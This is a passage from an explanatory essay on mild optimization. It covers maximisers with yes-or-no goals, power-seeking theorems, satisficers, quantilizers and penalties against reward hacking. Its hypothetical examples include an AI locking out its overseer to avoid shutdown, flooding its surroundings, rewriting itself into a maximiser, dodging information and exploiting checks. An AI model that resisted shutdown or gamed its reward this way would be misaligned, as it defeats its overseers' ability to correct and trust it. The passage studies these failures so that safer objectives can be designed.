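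This goal may not limit the broom's effort, even though it concerns only one cauldron and one deadline, and a few buckets of water should be enough. The broom's camera may be faulty, or its memory of filling the cauldron may be wrong. Under Cromwell's rule, a reasoner should never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so another bucket might still slightly raise the broom's estimated probability of success. Arbital concludes that there can be an endless series of policies, each taking more effort than the last and each slightly better by the broom's own measure.

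Here are three such plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Buckets of water | Probability of failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron, look at it once and stop | 20 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Keep adding water until 1 pm while a second broom watches for leaks | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Flood the workshop and lock the doors so that nobody can empty the cauldron | 20,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

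The third plan uses a thousand times as much water as the first and raises the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A maximiser still chooses it because it has the highest expected utility.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, separates two causes of the flood. Mickey's objective left out other things he cares about, such as a dry floor, and it required the broom to maximize the expected score. The flood exploits the omission, and the maximization explains why the broom looks for that exploit. If filling the cauldron once were enough for the broom, the missing condition about the floor would rarely matter.

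Adding the dry floor to the specification would rule out this flood, but the broom would still maximise the probability of a full cauldron and a dry floor. A binary reward also gives every failure the same score. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving the cauldron half empty, and another has a 0.05 percent chance of flooding the village. Even if the checker correctly counts both outcomes as failures, the second plan has the higher expected reward.

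Soares points out that maximisation can also give the broom a reason to resist being switched off. If there were a further 1 percent chance that Mickey would stop the broom too early, locking him out could add almost 0.01 to the probability of success, about ten times the gain from all the other precautions in the table.

### Thirty-two paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument before the cauldron version appeared. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to test repeatedly whether they meet the specification, and acquire more resources for further tests.

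Testing raises the probability of success only if it can lead to a correction. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that a batch is faulty, and each round of testing finds and repairs 90 percent of the remaining faults. The risk falls to 0.01 percent after one round and 0.001 percent after two, but it never reaches zero. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the same argument about an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips. As Danaher recounts in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom then imagines the AI building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

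Neither paperclip goal has a deadline. Adding one should stop the endless re-testing, because nothing the broom does after 1 pm can change whether the cauldron was full at 1 pm. A little doubt remains because the broom's clock may be wrong. But the deadline doesn't limit what the broom does beforehand, and Arbital notes that the goal doesn't forbid destroying the world afterwards.

### What it takes to stop the broom

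The argument assumes that the agent faces no penalty for effort, can always do something more, is never certain of success, and really does maximise. Dropping any of these four premises can stop the broom, though not always reliably.

The argument assumes that extra effort doesn't reduce the agent's utility. Bostrom states this premise openly when he says the paperclip agent continues only if there is "no relevant cost to the agent". Suppose instead that each bucket reduces the broom's utility by a small amount, c. The second plan uses 180 more buckets than the first and gains 0.0009, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.0009/180, or 0.000005. The third uses another 19,800 buckets to gain 0.00009, so c would have to be below about 0.0000000045. Filling the cauldron once is better than doing nothing as long as c is below about 0.05. Any c between 0.000005 and 0.05 therefore makes the broom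 fill the cauldron and stop. The upper limit is ten thousand times the lower one, so the designer wouldn't have to set c precisely.

With a much smaller penalty per precaution, the number of precautions the broom takes depends on how quickly their benefit shrinks. If the risk starts at 0.001 and each precaution halves it, the broom stops after 9 precautions when the penalty is one millionth each, and after 19 when it is one billionth. If n precautions instead leave a risk of 0.001/n, the broom takes 32 at the larger penalty and 1,000 at the smaller.

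A yes-or-no goal has the advantage of limiting how much an agent can gain from a more extreme plan. The simplest plan already succeeds with probability 0.999, so no other plan can improve on it by more than 0.001. A penalty of more than 0.001 for flooding the workshop would therefore rule out every plan that is certain to flood it. The gains would have no such limit if the goal were to collect as much water as possible. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares with a similar structure. If an agent can lose at most c by interfering with a region of the world, it will interfere when the resources it takes from there gain it more than c elsewhere.

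Hard tasks need a larger penalty. If the best ordinary plan works only half the time, an extreme plan could raise the expected reward by up to 0.5. The penalty must also apply to the right thing, since penalizing each bucket would not deter a broom that can flood the workshop by opening a sluice gate. Discounting rewards penalizes delay. If the broom receives its reward when it declares the job finished, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the reward by about 0.01 for each step of delay, ten times the whole remaining risk. But discounting wouldn't discourage a thousand brooms from working at once.

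LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a page on a discussion site about rationality and AI, applies the argument to an AI that has to paint one car pink. According to the page, the AI would use all the energy in the universe if, whatever it had already planned, spending one more erg (a tiny unit of energy) always allowed a slightly better plan. A broom that can only carry water from one tap doesn't meet this condition. Extreme plans can also backfire. Flooding the workshop might tip the cauldron over or bring Mickey back with an axe, in which case a less extreme plan would be more likely to succeed. But a more capable agent has more options and may be better at preventing interference, so the condition becomes more plausible as capability grows.

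The broom has a reason to add more water only while it doubts that the cauldron is full and will stay full. If it became completely certain, stopping and flooding the workshop would both have an expected reward of 1, so it would have no reason to prefer either. Real programs can reach this certainty by rounding. A common 32-bit format stores any probability within about 3 in 100 million of 1 as exactly 1. But a program that stores the probability of failure instead can represent far smaller risks, so the broom's behaviour would depend on which probability its program stores.

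Soares notes that a realistic program can't evaluate every possible action. It searches for a limited time and chooses an action with a relatively high score, a procedure he calls "sorta-argmax". A broom that considers only three ordinary plans won't choose to flood the workshop. On a faster computer, the same program might find more extreme plans with the same goal. Soares adds that one could program a system to tire, but that better searching doesn't by itself change how the system scores its actions. Satisficers, which accept any plan above a threshold, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of a base distribution, deliberately drop the assumption that the agent maximises.

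Soares and Arbital warn that limiting the main goal may not be enough. A subprocess could still maximise something of its own, such as the efficiency of the system's memory use.

### What training can and cannot reveal

The broom compares plans by calculating their consequences, but a policy trained on rewards need not do this. One objection is therefore that training can favour a more reliable plan only if the difference in reliability shows up in the rewards, and it hardly does when the plans are already very reliable.

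Suppose one plan fails with probability 0.001 and a more elaborate one with probability 0.0005. A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed to tell them apart at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

If two plans fail 0.1 and 0.05 percent of the time, telling them apart would take 47,000 attempts with each, in which the first would fail about 47 times and the second about 24. At failure rates of 10 and 5 percent, about 430 attempts with each would be enough. At 0.001 and 0.0005 percent, it would take about 4.7 million.

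A learning algorithm doesn't carry out this test, but its updates favour the safer plan on average. For a policy with one adjustable score per plan, however, the average push towards the safer plan is 2,000 times weaker than it would be if one plan always succeeded and the other always failed. If GRPO samples eight attempts at a time and the policy uses both plans equally often, all eight succeed in 99.4 percent of groups, and those groups provide no reward signal for updating the policy. Small penalties can easily reverse the preference. With a discount factor of 0.9999, ten extra steps reduce the return by about 0.001, twice what the safer plan gains.

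The policy must also try an extreme plan before rewards can reinforce it. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, make this point about Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. If an agent never leaves the first room, rewards elsewhere can't affect what it learns. They also caution that a policy trained with rewards may not pursue reward in new situations.

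The objection works well against policies that only repeat what training has reinforced, but it is much weaker against a system that plans with a model of the world, because such a system can calculate small differences in risk without experiencing them. Suppose a few hundred trials have shown that a broom watching for leaks misses one in ten. If the watchers' mistakes are independent, three watchers all miss a leak with probability 0.001, and four with probability 0.0001. Confirming that difference by trial would take more than 10,000 attempts with each arrangement, but the system can calculate it without any further trials. The calculation may be wrong, for instance because all the watchers miss leaks in the same dark corner, but a maximiser that trusted it would still add the fourth watcher.

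Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable trained agents may come to pursue internal goals in this way, using a model of their environment. Those goals might differ from the one the designer rewarded. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected human brains for genetic fitness but produced people who value love, justice and good food, and who use birth control. Similarly, a broom trained with a binary reward might have learned the goal of getting as much water into the cauldron as possible. During training, that goal could earn the same reward as the goal of filling the cauldron, but it is more open-ended.

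The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check that apparently did not exist, which shows that current systems can act on predictions about checks they have never encountered. But the incident is weak evidence for the cauldron argument, because some of the agents risked their own success to help the others.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

The broom that locks Mickey out is seeking power in a small way, to keep control over what happens. A series of theorems addresses how common such behaviour is across different goals. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate theirs with the video game Pac-Man. At one point, the player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The ghost is the best outcome in two of them and a piece of fruit is the best in four,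 so most of the assignments favour staying alive. Most yes-or-no goals favour it too. If one outcome has utility 1 and the others have 0, two of the three possible goals require Pac-Man to survive.

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions "retargetable" if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their main theorem is roughly as follows. Suppose every goal that leads to the smaller set has n rearrangements of its utilities that lead to the larger set, and no two such goals share any of these rearrangements. Then, among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Staying alive usually leaves an agent with more reachable outcomes, so most goals favour it.

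They prove that, under suitable symmetry conditions, this holds for seven decision rules, including choosing the best outcome, choosing the best of k randomly drawn options, satisficing, and quantilizing from a uniform base distribution. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under two of the six assignments and is equally likely to survive or die under the other four. The seven rules even include always choosing the worst outcome, since most assignments give the lowest utility to a piece of fruit. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to be good at achieving its goal.

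The theorem shows how many goals favour keeping options open, but not whether a particular goal does, so it can't establish that a broom with Mickey's goal will lock the door. For trained agents, retargetability also depends on what training can achieve. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change of reward can redirect it to outcomes beyond that room. They expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, but acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

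### Sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad argues that such theorems give little support to the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Keeping options open is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse a large gain in power if it requires sacrificing something else the agent values.

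Another objection is that designers don't choose a goal at random from all the possible rearrangements, so the proportion that favours power is weak evidence of the goal an agent will have. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Three of the four options are wrong, but this doesn't make a reasonably moral person likely to choose one of them.

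Thorstad's most original objection is to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021), which implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Their model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

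One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and value them similarly. But then its behaviour depends on how it values outcomes, so counting them is no longer enough to predict it. Alternatively, one could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, and designers could then avoid the danger by offering it to them. This option seems less secure than Thorstad suggests, because a designer needs to know what one particular agent will do, and the theorem describes only most rearrangements of its reward.

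Thorstad also objects that the speculation about internal goals in trained agents goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli prove and needs its own argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches the narrower conclusion that rationality biases agents with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. The first bias resembles the broom's precautions, but it doesn't show how far an agent will go.

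The cauldron argument starts from one known goal, so it avoids the objection to counting goals. It is still open to Thorstad's point about competing values, because extra effort can work against other things the agent values. In the example with three plans, a broom that valued a dry floor at more than 0.001 would fill the cauldron without flooding the workshop.

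## Objectives that stop short of maximising success

The broom floods the workshop because it picks whichever plan has the highest probability of success. A designer can keep the yes-or-no goal and change that rule. The main proposals are to accept any plan that meets a threshold, aim for a target without exceeding it, choose at random among good plans, or penalise unusual behaviour.

### Accepting any plan above a threshold

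*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for behaviour that aims for an aspiration level instead of an optimum. For a task with a binary reward, a satisficer accepts any plan whose probability of success exceeds some threshold, such as 0.95. Filling the cauldron, looking at it once and stopping succeeds with probability 0.999, so a satisficing broom may accept that plan. A maximiser would reject it because other plans are more likely to succeed.

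However, flooding the workshop succeeds with probability 0.99999, which is also above 0.95, so the result depends on how the program chooses among acceptable plans. If it considers plans in order of increasing effort and takes the first acceptable one, it will carry 20 buckets and stop. If it first finds the plan most likely to succeed and then checks it against the threshold, it will flood the workshop. LessWrong notes that at many points in a program, taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one.

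### Why a satisficer might turn into a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function and options achieves at least as high an expected utility. A satisficer that has found a complicated plan to meet the threshold could therefore become a maximiser instead and leave the details to its new self. If rewriting itself is easier than carrying out the plan, nothing in its objective discourages it from doing so.

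A reader called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally the Satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she refuses them. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because it meets her target, so her expected winnings are ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one before the toss.

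Other readers replied that a satisficer could choose a complete strategy in advance. Sally would then plan to refuse the nine paperclips, without rewriting anything. She would act like a maximiser in this game, but only because no weaker strategy reaches her target. If her target were 8.5, she could accept the nine paperclips.

Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers explicitly ban such tricks. That seems too strong for easy tasks such as carrying water, where an ordinary plan is simpler and the agent is likely to find it first. But if the agent can't solve a task by ordinary means, becoming or building a maximiser may well be the simplest plan that meets the threshold.

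*Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) describes an agent that must keep its expected utility within a range. For the broom, the probability of success might have to lie between 0.94 and 0.96. The broom then can't simply become a maximiser, because a maximiser would succeed too often. But it can still flood the workshop with probability 0.95 and otherwise do nothing. Armstrong recognises this failure and says in the discussion that the design isn't really any better than a satisficer.

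Such an agent may also avoid information. Armstrong imagines one that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, so it doesn't watch a video that would show whether the claim is true. A broom with a similar goal might avoid looking into the cauldron. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017), Armstrong says a version of this agent is not directly useful for anything. These posts support their arguments with small worked examples and contain no experiments.

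### Aiming for a target on average

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have turned a similar idea into an algorithm. Their project, SatisfIA, studies agents that try to make the expected value of some total equal a target, called the aspiration. If the total is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the aspiration is a target probability of success.

The agent uses a model of its environment to calculate, for every state and action, the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve. At each step, it picks one action that would give at most the current aspiration and another that would give at least that much. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the aspiration. After reaching the next state, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position between that state's lowest and highest expected totals.

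SatisfIA illustrates this with a shopping trip. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time with probability ⅔. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the agent aspires to 3 apples on average and takes public transport. This trip can yield between ⅔ × 3 = 2 and ⅔ × 6 = 4 apples on average, and 3 is halfway between these limits. If the agent reaches the market in time, it therefore aims for 4.5 apples, halfway between 3 and 6, by buying one or two packs with equal probability. Its overall average is ⅔ × 4.5 = 3 apples, although it returns with nothing a third of the time.

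SatisfIA proves that this procedure always hits a feasible aspiration if the model is correct and the agent can never return to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the final states and relies on the rescaling preserving averages.

A much worse algorithm, which decides once at random whether to maximise or minimise the total, has the same guarantee. SatisfIA warns that an agent asked to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level might randomise between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming. Hitting the target therefore does not make an agent safe. A target is useful because many policies hit it, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as changing little in its surroundings or behaving predictably. The designer still has to find criteria that exclude the harmful policies.

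In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once. The designer specifies a set of acceptable averages, such as buying ten pieces of fruit in total and paying at most one euro apiece. They prove that their algorithm keeps the averages inside this set if it starts with a feasible goal. The numerical confirmation they mention concerns the algorithm's running time, not whether it prevents exploits.

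With a binary reward alone, an exploit counts towards the aspiration just like a proper success. A delivery robot that aims to succeed 95 percent of the time could fling nearly every parcel and still meet its aspiration. To prevent this, the designer would have to measure something else, such as how hard each parcel lands. SatisfIA also assumes that people write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world. This excludes a single neural network that learns its own policy, such as a language model trained with RLVR.

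### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. It starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that part in the original proportions. With q = 0.1, an action well inside the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base distribution contains.

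Write D(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Dividing by q is the most the quantilizer ever does to a probability, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the water damage an action causes. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm from a quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01, and it holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. If people who carry water flood the workshop once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour floods it at most once in 100,000, even if flooding has the highest expected utility.

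Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If the cost is 1 for one action and 0 for every other, a rule with the guarantee can't make that action more than 1/q times as probable as before. The same limit applies to every action, so an agent maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows.

The bound also covers delegation. If people almost never respond to a request to fill a cauldron by building a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even if it would work extremely well. No such bound applies to a satisficer. Turner and Tadepalli showed that quantilizers tend to seek power under most goals, but their theorem uses a uniform base distribution, which gives strange actions as much weight as ordinary ones.

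The proof fails if the cost can be negative, meaning that some actions do good that the agent's utility function doesn't measure. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured good. The base distribution does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer whose best tenth lies entirely in the harmful half does 100 units of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

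### Sampling from the attempts that succeed

With a binary reward, quantilizing whole trajectories is particularly simple, because every trajectory scores either 1 or 0. Let p be the base policy's probability of passing the check. If q = p, the best fraction consists of exactly the accepted trajectories. The quantilizer then samples from the base policy conditioned on success, which gives each accepted trajectory y the probability

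Q(y) = π₀(y)/p

and each rejected one the probability 0. No trajectory becomes more than 1/p times as probable. With p = 0.2, a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million attempts happens at most five times in a million. This distribution is also the limit of the filter result as the KL penalty weakens.

The designer can trade success for safety by choosing a larger q. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, the agent succeeds half the time, and no trajectory becomes more than 2.5 times as probable. Choosing q below p gains nothing, since all accepted trajectories already have the highest score.

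*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer. The simplest method is to sample from the base policy until an attempt passes the check, which takes 1/p attempts on average. A language model can discard its failed drafts, whereas a robot's failed attempts may do damage it can't undo, such as breaking a vase. The bound still holds for the robot if every attempt starts from the same conditions. With p = 0.2, the robot makes five attempts on average, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so the expected number of disasters over the whole series is still five in a million.

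A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N samples and taking the best as a simpler approximation. With p = 0.2 and N = 10, at least one sample passes in 89 percent of cases. If the agent picks at random among those that pass, each accepted trajectory becomes about 4.5 times as probable as before.

### Where the bound gives little protection

Conditioning on success doesn't change the share of successful attempts that are exploits, so any exploit that is common in the base policy stays common. On impossible tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, only exploits pass, so every accepted attempt is an exploit, however rare exploits were in the base policy.

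The factor can also compound when an agent conditions many separate decisions on success. Suppose a disaster requires a strange choice at each of ten decisions, and the base policy makes that choice with probability 0.1 each time. The disaster then happens once in ten billion runs. If each decision has its own check, which the base policy passes with probability p = 0.2 and the strange choice always passes, conditioning on success raises the probability of the strange choice to 0.5 at every decision. The disaster then happens about once in 1,000 runs. For damage that adds up across decisions, such as water spilled at each one, the expected total still grows by at most a factor of five.

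Quantilizing the whole sequence with q = 0.2 would make the disaster at most five times as likely as under the base policy, but the agent would pass far fewer checks. The base policy passes an average of two of the ten checks, and the best fifth of its sequences pass an average of about 3.8. An agent that conditions each decision separately passes all ten.

Hard tasks cause a similar problem because p is tiny. If the base policy succeeds once in a million attempts, harm can increase by a factor of up to a million. A disaster with a base probability of one in a million could then be the only way the agent succeeds. Choosing q = 0.01 would limit the increase in harm to a factor of 100, but the agent would still succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. A related concern on LessWrong is that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of long-term goals if good outcomes are very unlikely given how things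 stand.

### A test on three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the reward differed from the real aim. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line quickly, but the reward was how far right the car was. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot had to move forward without falling, but the reward was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score. An agent can raise this score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault.

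The base distributions came from people's attempts at the games: 901 at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the attempts with the highest rewards. In all three games, an agent trained to maximise the reward earned a lot of it but did badly at the real aim, where the quantilizers did better.

Imitating all the attempts was a stronger alternative. A quantilizer clearly outperformed it only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, which leaves about 38 attempts to learn from. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This pattern doesn't match the theory, which guarantees results only for Video Pinball, where the unmeasured part of performance can never be positive. Carey notes that the guarantee may not hold for the trained agents, because they only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a limited sample of the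 base distribution.

### Penalising unusual states

The usual KL penalty compares the trained policy with the base policy one action at a time. Like a limit on each separate decision, it can miss differences that build up over time. In an example from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy gives a simulated patient with diabetes slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy would. The penalty is small, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

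One method penalises differences in how often the trained policy and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², between these frequencies under the trained policy (μ) and under the base policy (μ₀). This is the average of μ/μ₀ over the trained policy's visits, minus 1, and it rises steeply for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If the trained policy visits a state 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, that state contributes a ratio of 1,000 to the average, whereas KL divergence uses the ratio's natural logarithm, about 7.

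Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 under the base policy. Measure each policy's gains over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

If the right-hand side is positive, the trained policy gets a higher true reward than the base policy, even though nobody has measured that reward.

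The clumsy delivery robot gives an example if each attempt is treated as a single step. Its base policy carries 60 percent of parcels and flings 10 percent, and r is about 0.81. For a policy that always carries, χ² is 1/0.6 − 1, or about 0.67. The formula guarantees that the success rate rises by at least 7 percentage points, and the actual rise is 38 points. For a policy that always flings, χ² is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. The right-hand side is negative, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement, and the success rate falls to zero.

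However, the penalty doesn't eliminate flinging. At the strength the theorem suggests, the policy with the highest penalised reward carries about 85 percent of parcels and flings 15 percent. Its success rate is 81 percent, up from 57, but its hacked share is still about 15 percent, as in the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments with graded rewards. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and a policy trained on it without a penalty kept cars from joining the motorway so that the others could drive faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers being better:

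| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

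Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. The penalty on visits did better than the usual penalty on actions in all five environments, though only slightly for the chatbot. The chatbot gives a single response, so penalising its visits is the same as penalising its actions, and the small improvement comes only from using χ² instead of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty on visits achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

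For each penalty, these figures use the strength found to give the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They also found that some policies trained with the penalty still entered states that the base policy never visits. The theorem doesn't cover these policies, because a correlation under the base policy implies nothing about rewards in those states. The penalty uses a neural network to estimate how unusual each state is, and the original method trained this network too little. More training substantially reduced visits to new states.

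Liu and colleagues propose training the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. In their experiments, this improved worst-case scores over the earlier method while keeping true rewards competitive. The correlation still has to be chosen by hand. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. In the pandemic and blood sugar simulations, the network detected no visits to new states, but they could not rule out that it had missed some.
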